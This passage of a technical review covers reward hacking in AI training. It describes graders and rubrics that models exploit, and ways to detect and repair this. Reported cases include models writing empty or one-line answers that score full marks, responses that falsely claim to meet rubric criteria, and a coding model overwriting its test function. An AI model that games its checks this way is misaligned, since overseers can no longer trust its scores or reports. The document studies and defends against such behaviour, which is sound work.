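| Instructions, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Health, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | not detected |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | not detected |
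| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | not detected |

The agent's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of the fixed-format run, where the habit developed slowly and the estimate was still within the range. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found a shortcut in every run but dated the onset less accurately, with an average error of 33 to 70 steps depending on the underlying model. The fixed monitor missed half the shortcuts, and access to the scores didn't help it. A blessing at the end of one health answer is unremarkable, and it can only be recognized as a habit by comparing the answer with earlier ones.

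Each of the six runs contained a single planted shortcut, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a detector raises a false alarm or how well it handles several shortcuts at once. The results do suggest checking more often than every few hundred steps, since a team could otherwise miss the whole transition. In every run except the fixed-format one, use of the feature grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset.

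A general benchmark may not reveal the problem either. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for self-praise when training a model to follow instructions. The model scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But it scored higher than the other model, 10.5 to 8.5, on Arena-Hard, a broader test in which a language model compares answers. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences that the model had learned to exploit.

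### Full marks for a bad answer

The two-judge comparisons above test whether the training judge applied its rubric correctly. To find what the rubric omits, someone has to grade the output without it. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare answers from the trained policy and the starting model, once using the rubric and once on general quality. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged general quality.

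On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this pattern. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or check that something is absent. Training raised the policy's success on the first group from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

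This evidence is correlational, and the panel's general preferences are only a proxy. Language-model judges often rate long answers higher, but that bias would have helped the trained policy, so it can't explain why the panel preferred the starting model.

An omission is easier to see in a one-line "abstract". In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write artificial abstracts in biology that could replace private texts in research. Each prompt specified eight attributes, including the research area, organism, data type and goal of the study. A language model identified the attributes of the output, and the reward was the share that matched the prompt.

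During reinforcement learning, the policy began to write very short abstracts. The real abstracts averaged about 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but one of the policy's was a single sentence about an experiment on whether changing how spatial memories form preserves synaptic plasticity in fruit fly (*Drosophila*) larvae. It scored 8 out of 8. The judge checked each of the eight attributes separately, and none required the length or detail of an abstract. One attribute was that the study mentioned no specific disease, which almost any short sentence satisfies.

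This is mainly an omission, but it may also include an error. The prompt specified a sample of cell or animal replicates, and the judge gave credit for this although the sentence mentions no sample. Mahmoud and colleagues would class that as content the judge inferred. Correcting it would lower the score only to 7 out of 8, still far too high for one sentence.

Hu and colleagues noticed the problem because MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real ones, fell sharply as the reward rose. Such a measure can reveal an unexpected shortcut because it doesn't use a list of criteria, but its scores depend on the model that converts the texts into numbers for comparison. Hu and colleagues found that weaker models gave the same texts inflated scores, and some models commonly used for this purpose read at most the first 75 to 256 tokens. In this case,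 counting the words in each abstract would have been enough to reveal the shortcut.

### Tracing the goblins

A drop in quality doesn't show what caused it, especially if training combines many rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one habit to its source. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The case was mild because the answers were otherwise useful, and no drop in test scores revealed the habit.

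The first clue came from people reading the model's output. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include both in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming at the time.

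The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time the company checked where they appeared. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, one of which was called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78.

This narrowed the possible causes, but the instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language and could have produced some of the goblins on their own. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

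Comparing outputs for the same task ensures that the reward doesn't appear to favour goblins only because they turn up in easier tasks. But the figure counts datasets without measuring how strong the preference was, and a reward with no preference would come out positive in about half of them. The outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing the creature with a dull word and scoring the text again would show whether the reward favoured the creature itself or the playful writing around it.

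The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words during training in both conditions, found that it rose by nearly the same proportion in each, and concluded that the habit had transferred from one to the other. Later training could then strengthen the habit, because developers who fine-tune a model on earlier outputs also train it on any tics in those outputs. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

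OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool. A designer who looked only at GPT-5.5's current settings would not have found the original reward.

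This account comes from the company that built the models. The evidence for transfer is that two rates rose together, not a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward. Even so, several separate findings support the explanation.

The goblins are harder to classify as an omission or an error. A goblin metaphor is playful, so a reward for playful style may have scored each one correctly. The repetition annoyed people, but a score for one answer at a time can't measure how often the same joke appears across a million conversations. This suggests an omission. If the reward favoured the word "goblin" even where it added nothing playful, that would be an error.

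### A procedure for tracing a shortcut

The same steps work for a filter, best-of-n and reinforcement learning. With a filter, the comparison is between the accepted texts and everything the generator wrote.

1. **Read samples.** Take outputs from the starting model, an intermediate checkpoint and the latest one, all for the same prompts. Include some random outputs and some of the highest-scoring, and read extra samples for the hardest prompts, where an accepted shortcut can have the most effect on training. Fifty from each group is enough to reveal a common habit. Reading comes first because a count needs something to look for, and OpenAI counted goblins only after a person had noticed them.

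2. **Count what recurs.** Compare openings, endings, subjects, genres and lengths with those of the starting model, and record how many different prompts each feature appears under. Suppose an author's note follows 10 of 500 prompts before training and 45 of 500 afterwards. The rate has risen from 2% to 9%, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.09 × 0.91/500), or about 1.4 points. A rise of 7 points is about five times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Anyone who counts thousands of phrases will find some large differences by luck, so a suspicious one needs a second count on new samples.

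3. **Compare matched outputs.** For each prompt, subtract the average score of outputs without the feature from the average score of those with it. Do this separately for every reward that contributes to the total. Then add or remove the feature in otherwise identical texts and score them again, as OpenAI's researchers did when they added "What should I do?" to summaries. If the score changes, the feature itself earns the reward. If it doesn't, something that usually accompanies the feature may be responsible. An author's note fills the whole continuation, so the test there is to replace it with an ordinary next sentence. If no current reward favours the feature, the next place to look is the fine-tuning data, including outputs from earlier models.

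4. **Decide between omission and error.** Give the suspicious outputs to careful human graders with the exact question that the classifier was meant to answer, and hide its scores. If the graders reach the same answer as the classifier but the output still fails the goal, the fault is an omission. If they reach a different answer, it is an error. With a rubric, they should do this for each criterion, because one output can involve both faults, as the fruit-fly abstract probably did. Then ask them whether the output does the job as a whole, and if not, why. For an author's note after a falling bomb, they would agree that nobody gets hurt and object that the story has stopped, and that objection identifies the part of the goal missing from the score.

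## Choosing a repair

A repair has to match the cause. Retraining a classifier can make it measure its criterion more accurately, but this doesn't help if the criterion omits part of the goal. Designers can also optimise the score less strongly, which limits the harm from both omissions and classifier errors but achieves less of the improvement they wanted.

### Adding what the score leaves out

In the invented example, the generator wrote 200 author's notes and 9,800 story continuations after a tense scene, and the strict threshold accepted 180 notes and 196 continuations. Suppose the designers replace the classifier with a perfect one, which accepts exactly the texts in which nobody gets hurt. All 200 notes pass. If 2% of the continuations are harmless, 196 of them pass too, and notes rise from 48% to 50.5% of the accepted texts. If 60% are harmless, notes fall to 3.3%, because the perfect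 classifier accepts thousands of harmless continuations that the old one rejected.

Even a perfect injury classifier accepts all of the notes, so their share never falls below the 2% in the generator's own output.

The designers could keep the strict threshold and add a second classifier that checks whether the text continues the scene. If it accepts 95% of story continuations and 5% of notes, whatever their injury scores, 9 notes and about 186 stories remain, so notes make up 4.6% of the accepted texts. The generator would then need about 51 attempts for each accepted text instead of 27.

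In reinforcement learning, the designers have to combine both scores into one reward, and a small weight on the continuation score may not be enough to make stories score higher than notes. In the earlier example, notes scored 0.99 for safety and stories scored 0.60. Suppose notes score 0.05 for continuation and stories score 0.95. If the designers multiply the continuation score by a weight w and add it to the safety score, stories gain 0.90w relative to notes, so notes keep the higher reward until w exceeds 0.39/0.90, or about 0.43. Multiplying the two scores together avoids the choice of weight and gives a note about 0.05 and a story 0.57.

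In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of repair on images. They trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev against a reward model based on about 5 million human votes between pairs of images. Such votes reflect how good an image looks, but carry little information about whether it contains everything in the prompt. A language model then compared images from the trained and original generators on 1,000 prompts. With the preference reward alone, the trained generator won 50.7% of the comparisons, so training had barely improved it.

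The researchers also had a language model turn each of 10,000 training prompts into a checklist of about 18 yes-or-no questions. Adding the share of questions answered "yes" to the reward raised the win rate to 58.9%. Using the checklist without the preference reward gave only 36.6%, so neither score could replace the other.

With the checklist, the trained generator had a new problem and added unwanted objects. When one prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Extra objects may make the requested content easier for the judge to recognise. Ban and colleagues added questions about unwanted content to the checklist. Using these questions on every prompt raised the win rate to 60.5%, and using them only on prompts that called for a literal reading raised it to 64.2%. On other prompts, the questions had penalised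 legitimate creative choices.

These figures come from single training runs, and the researchers reported the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts. But human voters confirmed the improvement in blind comparisons on a public leaderboard, where the generator's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190.

Some faults can be seen only by comparing the trained model with the original. The trained image generator drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration, and a single image doesn't show how much realism is too much. Ban and colleagues therefore had a judge compare each image with one the original generator made for the same prompt. They showed each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second image.

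For a story generator, the judge could decide whether an output continues the scene at least as well as an unfiltered continuation. Redwood's quality test compared outputs this way, but only to choose a threshold for the whole system. Using the comparison on every output would require an extra continuation and two judgements for each. It would also miss faults that the original generator shares, since the unfiltered continuation might also be an author's note.

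### Attacking a rubric before training

Designers can add a missing requirement only if they notice the gap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate the search with RubricArmor, a system that attacks and repairs a rubric before training begins:

1. A language model drafts a rubric for a prompt.
2. An attacker model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and it names the defect.
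3. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the criteria. The system keeps the revision if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model approves the new rubric.

The loop over steps 2 to 4 runs for up to seven rounds and stops after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't state what a correct definition contains, so a wrong one passes. The loop can repair both kinds of gap, so designers can use it before they know which kind a rubric has.

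The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was better. On average, a judge using RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, versus 74.0% with the best competing method and 70.1% with the first drafts. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so longer lists don't explain the gain.

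They then used rubrics from five methods to train three small models with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. For example, on a test that corrects for answer length, the 7-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 33.6% when trained with RubricArmor's rubrics and 32.4% with the next best.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect. The trained models did better, but the researchers did not count shortcuts or compare the training reward with a gold score during training. The method needs many model calls, but only once per rubric, and the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the criteria. The attacker also looks for anything that can pass, whether or not the policy is likely to write it, so designers still need to measure exposure to know which gaps matter most.

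### Stress tests of generated rubrics

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such attacks succeed against rubrics written by language models. Each of its 169 tasks supplies a few documents and requires a conclusion they can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. One task requires a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents contain no trials on preventing infection. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", because no trial existed. An attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36. The judge had followed the rubric, so a more accurate judge would have made the same mistake.

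Eleven models wrote rubrics from a neutral prompt. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it scored at least as high as the honest answer and a separate checking model found that it broke the task's rules on permitted claims. Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 hard tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. The researchers chose these tasks because attacks had succeeded against at least two of three reference models, so the selection partly explains the high rates.

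Rubrics that followed the task's own rules on permitted claims withstood every attack on the hard tasks. Adding a general reminder to the prompt, telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence, was much less effective. With the reminder, attack success rates on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 would be unusual if the reminder had no effect (p = 0.039, not corrected for testing three models).

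The percentages depend heavily on the checking model. For the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the success rate was 33%, 67% or 76%, depending on which of three checkers was used. Rubrics also vary when the same model writes them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six for each hard task, and in 27 of the 45 tasks some failed while others withstood attack. Designers should therefore attack several drafts of a rubric and use more than one checker. Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these rubrics, so their rates show what a determined attacker can do, which may differ from what a policy would learn in training.

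### Making the grader harder to fool

When a classifier makes errors on the property it is meant to detect, the designers can retrain it on its mistakes, as Redwood did, or replace it with a stronger one. If the classifier is an LLM judge, they can also change its instructions.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, tested new instructions on responses from a model that had learned to vouch for its own answers. They had fine-tuned the model on answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was instructed to maximise the score. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses for referring to the rubric or claiming to be correct or complete. One response to a question asking for a physics derivation claimed to contain the derivation, to be at least 7,000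 words long and to meet the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks.

The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with new instructions not to credit bare claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The average score for all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.422, and then to 0.404 when the researchers also removed credit wherever the quotation was missing, was only a heading or merely asked for an answer. Most of the drop came from the new instructions, so the judge could usually tell a claim from real content when told to look for the difference.

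The effect on good answers is less clear. Regrading lowered the average score of another model, trained on the larger model's word-by-word probabilities instead of its finished answers, only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the researchers regraded just the 1.7% of its responses that the keyword search flagged. They also did this only after training, and nobody has shown what a policy would learn to write if the stricter judge supplied the reward.

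A model might learn a different shortcut when a repair blocks the first. In a second run, the larger model had instructions to write a complete answer, with no mention of maximising the score. The trained model began to write outlines, with bullet points telling the reader to discuss a topic or provide an example. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of the responses as outlines, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Lyu and colleagues' policies also switched to another pattern when the researchers masked the usual one.

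The difference between the two starting models suggests that designers can also reduce a model's propensity to take the shortcut. Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning answers already contained claims of compliance, which the reward then reinforced. Removing such claims from the data before training may therefore prevent a shortcut that the judge would accept. OpenAI similarly filtered creature words from its training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins.

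### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues, whose two-judge runs showed quality falling as the training reward rose, tried a repair called *rubric dropout*, which leaves the judge unchanged. At each training step, they drop a random fraction f of the rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All outputs for the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still grades every output on the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

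The aim is to make narrow shortcuts a less reliable source of reward. Suppose one answer leads its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion drops out half the time, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The variance of the lead is

f(1 − f) × Σd²,

where d is the lead on each criterion. This gives a standard deviation of 2 points for the narrow answer and 1 for the broad one. Noise of this kind should slow learning, so the narrow behaviour should spread more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

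With f at about 50%, the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400–600 was 30.1% on medical questions, compared with 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4%. Across three model sizes, with f at about 30% or 50%, the gains ranged from zero to 3.0 points on medical questions and from 2.1 to 7.0 on science questions. Quality still declined late in training. In the largest science run, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without it. With f at 60%, the average medical score was half a point lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of the goal.

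The medical gains may be mostly noise. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice on medical questions with 50% dropout, and the runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The reported gain of 3.0 points comes from the better run. The science gains are larger and appear at every model size, but each comes from a single run.

Ordinary dropout is weaker when a rubric repeats a requirement in different words. If three criteria express the same requirement and each drops out half the time, all three drop out together only one time in eight, and the rest of the time at least one copy can still reward the shortcut. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. In the reported comparisons, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. But the 2.8-point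 difference comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical runs and uses the weaker of the two ordinary-dropout runs. The stronger one scored higher than both block-dropout runs.

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. It also wouldn't stop a shortcut that fools the judge on every criterion, such as a general claim to have met the rubric, because that claim gets full marks on any subset of the criteria. Dropout can't be used in a system with only one injury classifier, because it needs several criteria to choose from.

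### Limiting the optimisation

Designers who can't yet repair a score can optimize against it less strongly. In the author's-note example, a looser threshold and a stronger KL penalty (a higher β) each cut the share of notes from about half to about 3%. Either change also gives up some of the benefit of a correct score. For example, a looser injury threshold lets more injuries through.

Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before quality declined. In Yang and colleagues' largest science run without dropout, the gold score peaked at 67.5%, about ten points above the average late in the run with 50% dropout. The peak with 50% dropout was only slightly higher, at 69.8%, so dropout mainly limits the damage when a run goes on too long.

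Stopping at the right time requires a gold judge that doesn't share the training judge's blind spots. Stopping early also doesn't help much if the shortcut takes over before the policy has learned anything useful. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy was already exploiting the judge by step 40.

A KL penalty works throughout training and needs no extra judge, but designers have to choose a suitable strength. Wang, Shi and colleagues list a default KL coefficient of 0.001, which may have been far too small to discourage the claims of compliance.

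### When a KL penalty can fail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no KL penalty is strong enough for some kinds of error. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if, as t grows, the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than e<sup>−ct</sup> for every positive constant c. Huge errors are then rare, but still too common for a KL penalty to work.

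To see why, let p be the probability that the starting model writes a text with a score above t. We can construct a policy that chooses one of those texts with a small probability ε and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average score is at least about εt higher than the starting model's, but its KL divergence from the starting model is at most ε × ln(1/p).

Suppose p = 1/t². With t = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the average score rises by at least about 10, for a divergence of at most 0.14 nats. With t = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.001%, the divergence for the same gain is at most 0.0003 nats. A larger t makes it smaller still, so the policy can gain any amount of proxy reward for almost no penalty, whatever the value of β. True quality barely changes, because almost all the output still comes from the starting model.

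This doesn't work with a light tail. If p = e<sup>−t</sup>, any policy that raises the average score by 10 needs a divergence of at least 7.6 nats. With a heavy tail, the constant Z in the formula for the best policy π* is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

The result assumes that true quality doesn't itself have a heavy tail. Kwa and co-authors also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality can increase without limit as the penalty weakens. But independence is a strong assumption here, because a degenerate shortcut is a kind of text whose error is consistently high.

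The heavy-tail problem can't arise when the score is bounded, either because it is a probability or because the designers capped the reward. Kwa and co-authors measured several existing reward models and found their scores consistent with light-tailed errors. Even with a heavy tail, the proof shows only that bad policies exist, and training can't reinforce a one-in-a-trillion text that the policy never samples. But a bounded score isn't necessarily safe, since every score in the author's-note example was between 0 and 1.

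Another possible answer is to use a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which *Correlated Proxies* recommends. For a text generator, this is the average of (π/π<sub>0</sub> − 1)² over the starting model's texts. It penalises large increases in the probability of rare texts much more heavily than KL divergence does. If p = 1/t³, the policy with t = 1,000 and ε = 1% has a KL divergence of at most 0.21 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The average error can rise by at most √(χ² × Var(error)), so this penalty limits exploitation whenever the error has a finite variance, even if its tail is heavy.

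### Penalising or discarding flagged outputs

If a monitor can recognise a shortcut, the designers can penalise the reward of each flagged output or exclude the output from the training update. One benchmark compared these interventions. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 4B on programming problems and left a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that tested its code. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of cases. It learned to exploit the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and after training it cheated on about 79% of test problems.

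With a perfectly accurate monitor, a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer kept cheating near zero, and screening kept it to 0.9%. In both cases, the model coded at least as well as one trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because the model still overwrote the test function in some correct answers, which the monitor didn't count as cheating.

The researchers then reduced the monitor's accuracy to 90% or 70% by reversing some of its verdicts. Penalties still prevented more cheating than screening did, but they hurt coding performance more. At 90% accuracy, the model learned to cheat in one of the three runs with a penalty, which brought the average cheating rate to 15%.

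Penalizing outputs flagged by an inaccurate monitor greatly reduces performance because cheating is rare at first. In a batch of 256 outputs at the initial cheating rate of 0.09%, a monitor that is wrong 10% of the time flags, on average, about 26 honest outputs and only 0.2 dishonest ones. A penalty discourages these honest answers, whereas screening only discards them. A penalty is therefore the better choice when the monitor is accurate, but when it is inaccurate, the designers have to weigh the remaining cheating against the lost performance.

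A monitor's accuracy before training can be misleading. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was 67% accurate at detecting cheating in held-out examples but only about 50% accurate during training. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was 80% accurate during training, and a penalty based on it reduced cheating to zero. The probe worked better than a monitor that was 90% accurate, so the kind of mistakes a monitor makes evidently matters as well as how many it makes.

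In this benchmark, a program could check exactly for cheating, which is rarely possible with prose. A monitor might recognise author's notes reliably but would have more trouble with a story that is merely evasive. Ban and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with images, and used their detectors for garbled lettering and unwanted realism as a veto. A detection cancelled any positive preference score and had no other effect. The generator's win rate was 63.5% with the veto and 52.6% when the detectors' outputs were a separate term in the reward.

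One likely reason is that a separate term rewards a poor image just for avoiding the fault, while the veto doesn't. The veto is therefore a safer way to use an uncertain detector. But the version without detectors won 64.2%, so the veto didn't improve the overall result, and a detector for a known fault may not make the output better as a whole.

### Matching the repair to the cause

A repair can make one shortcut less common and still fail, because another shortcut may take its place. The checks in the table therefore also cover output quality.

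| Cause | Repair | Main cost | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the score ignores part of the goal | Add a score for the missing part, or compare with the unmodified generator's output | More judging and more rejected texts | People who can't see the scores find that accepted texts do the whole job, especially on hard prompts |
| Omission or vague criteria in a rubric | Attack and revise the rubric before training | Many model calls per rubric | New attacks fail under several checkers, and good answers still score well |
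| Error: the judge credits claims without content | Use a stronger judge, or require quoted evidence | Slower or more expensive grading | Empty claims lose credit while good answers keep it, and the gold score improves in a new training run |
| Error: a narrow habit satisfies a few criteria | Rubric dropout, in blocks if criteria overlap | A noisier reward | The late gold score improves across repeated runs |
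| Either: the starting model already has the habit | Clean the fine-tuning data | Another round of fine-tuning | The habit is rarer in new samples before reinforcement learning, and doesn't return during it |
| Either: nobody has repaired the score yet | KL penalty, early stopping or a looser threshold | Less of the improvement the designers wanted | The gold score stays above the starting model's, including on hard prompts |
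| Either: a monitor can recognise the shortcut | Penalty, screening or veto | Mistakes that punish or waste good outputs | A different detector finds fewer cases, and performance matches a run without the shortcut |

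## What a shortcut shows about the classifier, the model and the goal

A shortcut alone seldom establishes broad conclusions about the classifier, the model or the goal, although there is good evidence for such conclusions in some cases. Someone who reads about the author's note, for example, may decide that Redwood's classifier never learned what an injury is, that the model wanted a high score, or that no proxy can survive strong optimisation.

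### Whether the classifier learned the concept

The best reason to doubt that a classifier has learned a concept is that many classifiers rely on false cues. Pang and colleagues describe three sources of such cues in labelled data.

One is a labelling mistake that follows a pattern. If annotators grading negotiations carelessly approve every long paragraph, the classifier will learn to reward length. The planted Sudoku grids that ended in 7 imitated this kind of mistake.

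Labels can also be correct while the sample is skewed. In the translation data, experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors, which is why the ellipsis scored so well. In another run, the favoured word was "conduct". It made up 0.01% of the words, but about 95% of its occurrences had a "no error" label. The trained model wrote that 66 countries had "been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus. The training didn't improve the translations. They never scored above 21.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 23.1 for a model trained only to imitate human translations.

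The third source is a gap in what the training data covers. Pang and colleagues trained a Sudoku classifier on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all of which ended in 1. It was 96.5% accurate on test grids of the same kind. It accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another digit. A generator trained against this classifier soon reached an average reward above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

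Anyone who understands Sudoku knows that the last digit doesn't decide whether a grid is valid. This classifier had evidently learned a rule that agreed with validity on its training grids but often disagreed elsewhere. The test couldn't reveal this because the test grids, like the training grids, ended in 1. It would still be too strong to say that this classifier never learned the concept, since it rejected 999 of 1,000 invalid grids within its range. It would also be wrong to say this of the classifier that accepted grids ending in 7, because that classifier had learned its labels faithfully and the labels were at fault.

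Redwood's classifier made a more blatant mistake, which Ziegler (dmz on LessWrong) described in a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). A colleague used the rewriting tool to follow a calm garden scene with a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass. The example took about 40 minutes to find.

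In the retrospective, Ziegler blames the classifier's limited ability. A small model can misunderstand a scene even if it is "trying its best", so he counts a missed injury as a failure of capability, not of intent. A follow-up check supports this explanation, because it showed that the classifiers were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. At a 50% threshold, the classifier rated more than 99% of the held-out examples made with the tool as harmless, although labellers had marked 79% of the training examples made with it as injurious.

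Readers of the post argued about whether a more capable model would have detected the injury. Quintin Pope gave the passage to GPT-3, a much larger model. When he asked whether the text contained violence or injury, GPT-3 got it wrong. When his prompt led it through the text one sentence at a time, it found no violence or injury in the garden and then identified the death. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the passage came from an attack on one particular model. He thought the relevant test was how easily someone could find failures in the new model by attacking it with the same tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed without the sentence-by-sentence prompt, so the improvement came from the reasoning, not the change of model.

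Thomas's point about reliability still holds, because nobody in the discussion attacked the new arrangement. An attack would have required different tools, because Redwood's tool calculated how each word affected a single score, whereas GPT-3's written reasoning ended in a yes or a no. Pope suggested generating several chains of reasoning and flagging the text if enough of them reported an injury.

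In Pope's result, a network with the same weights answered one prompt wrongly and another correctly, so a wrong verdict can mean that a model failed to apply a concept it had, not that it lacked the concept. The evidence is a single passage and a prompt whose wording Pope had adjusted, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Better classifiers can also have worse blind spots. For example, Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge recognised more correct answers than the original but also accepted more meaningless symbols.

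None of this applies to an omission like the author's note, since the classifier made no mistake. The note's low score also doesn't show whether the classifier recognises injuries or only action scenes. A tester could check by adding an injury to a similar note: "So, this is my first fan fiction, and I broke two fingers typing it." If the injury score rises sharply, the classifier is responding to more than the genre.

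One of Pang and colleagues' cases could be classed as either an omission or an error. They trained a model to summarise several articles at once, rewarding it according to a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to the articles. The classifier was 79% accurate, and the shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens. More than 90% of the trained model's summaries had two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues treat this as a gap in the classifier's training data, but they concede that a nearly empty summary can technically be faithful. If it is, the classifier was right, but the score did not measure whether a summary told the reader anything, so labelling more short summaries for faithfulness would not fix the problem.

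### Whether the model wants a high score

Redwood's researchers never trained the generator on the classifier's scores, so it can't have had a motive to exploit the classifier, though people often describe shortcuts that way, saying a model "discovers" a loophole or "games" its grader. In reinforcement learning, the score does change the model, and researchers disagree about what kind of model results.

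In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that the usual training methods for language models are unlikely to produce an agent whose main aim is reward. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

In one of his examples, a person trains an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processing that led to it, which was about rubbish, bins and how to grip things. If the system later learns that the button causes these changes, training has still given it no tendency to seize the button, because thoughts about the button never led to a press. If the system already aims to get rubbish put away, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would change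 that aim.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that pursue reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced people who aim at genetic fitness, and it did not. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward.

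Pang and colleagues' translation model fits this account. It was a small, specialised network with no apparent way to represent a grader, yet it filled its translations with ellipses. The mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models also fit, because they spread to conversations where the Nerdy reward didn't apply, as a habit would.

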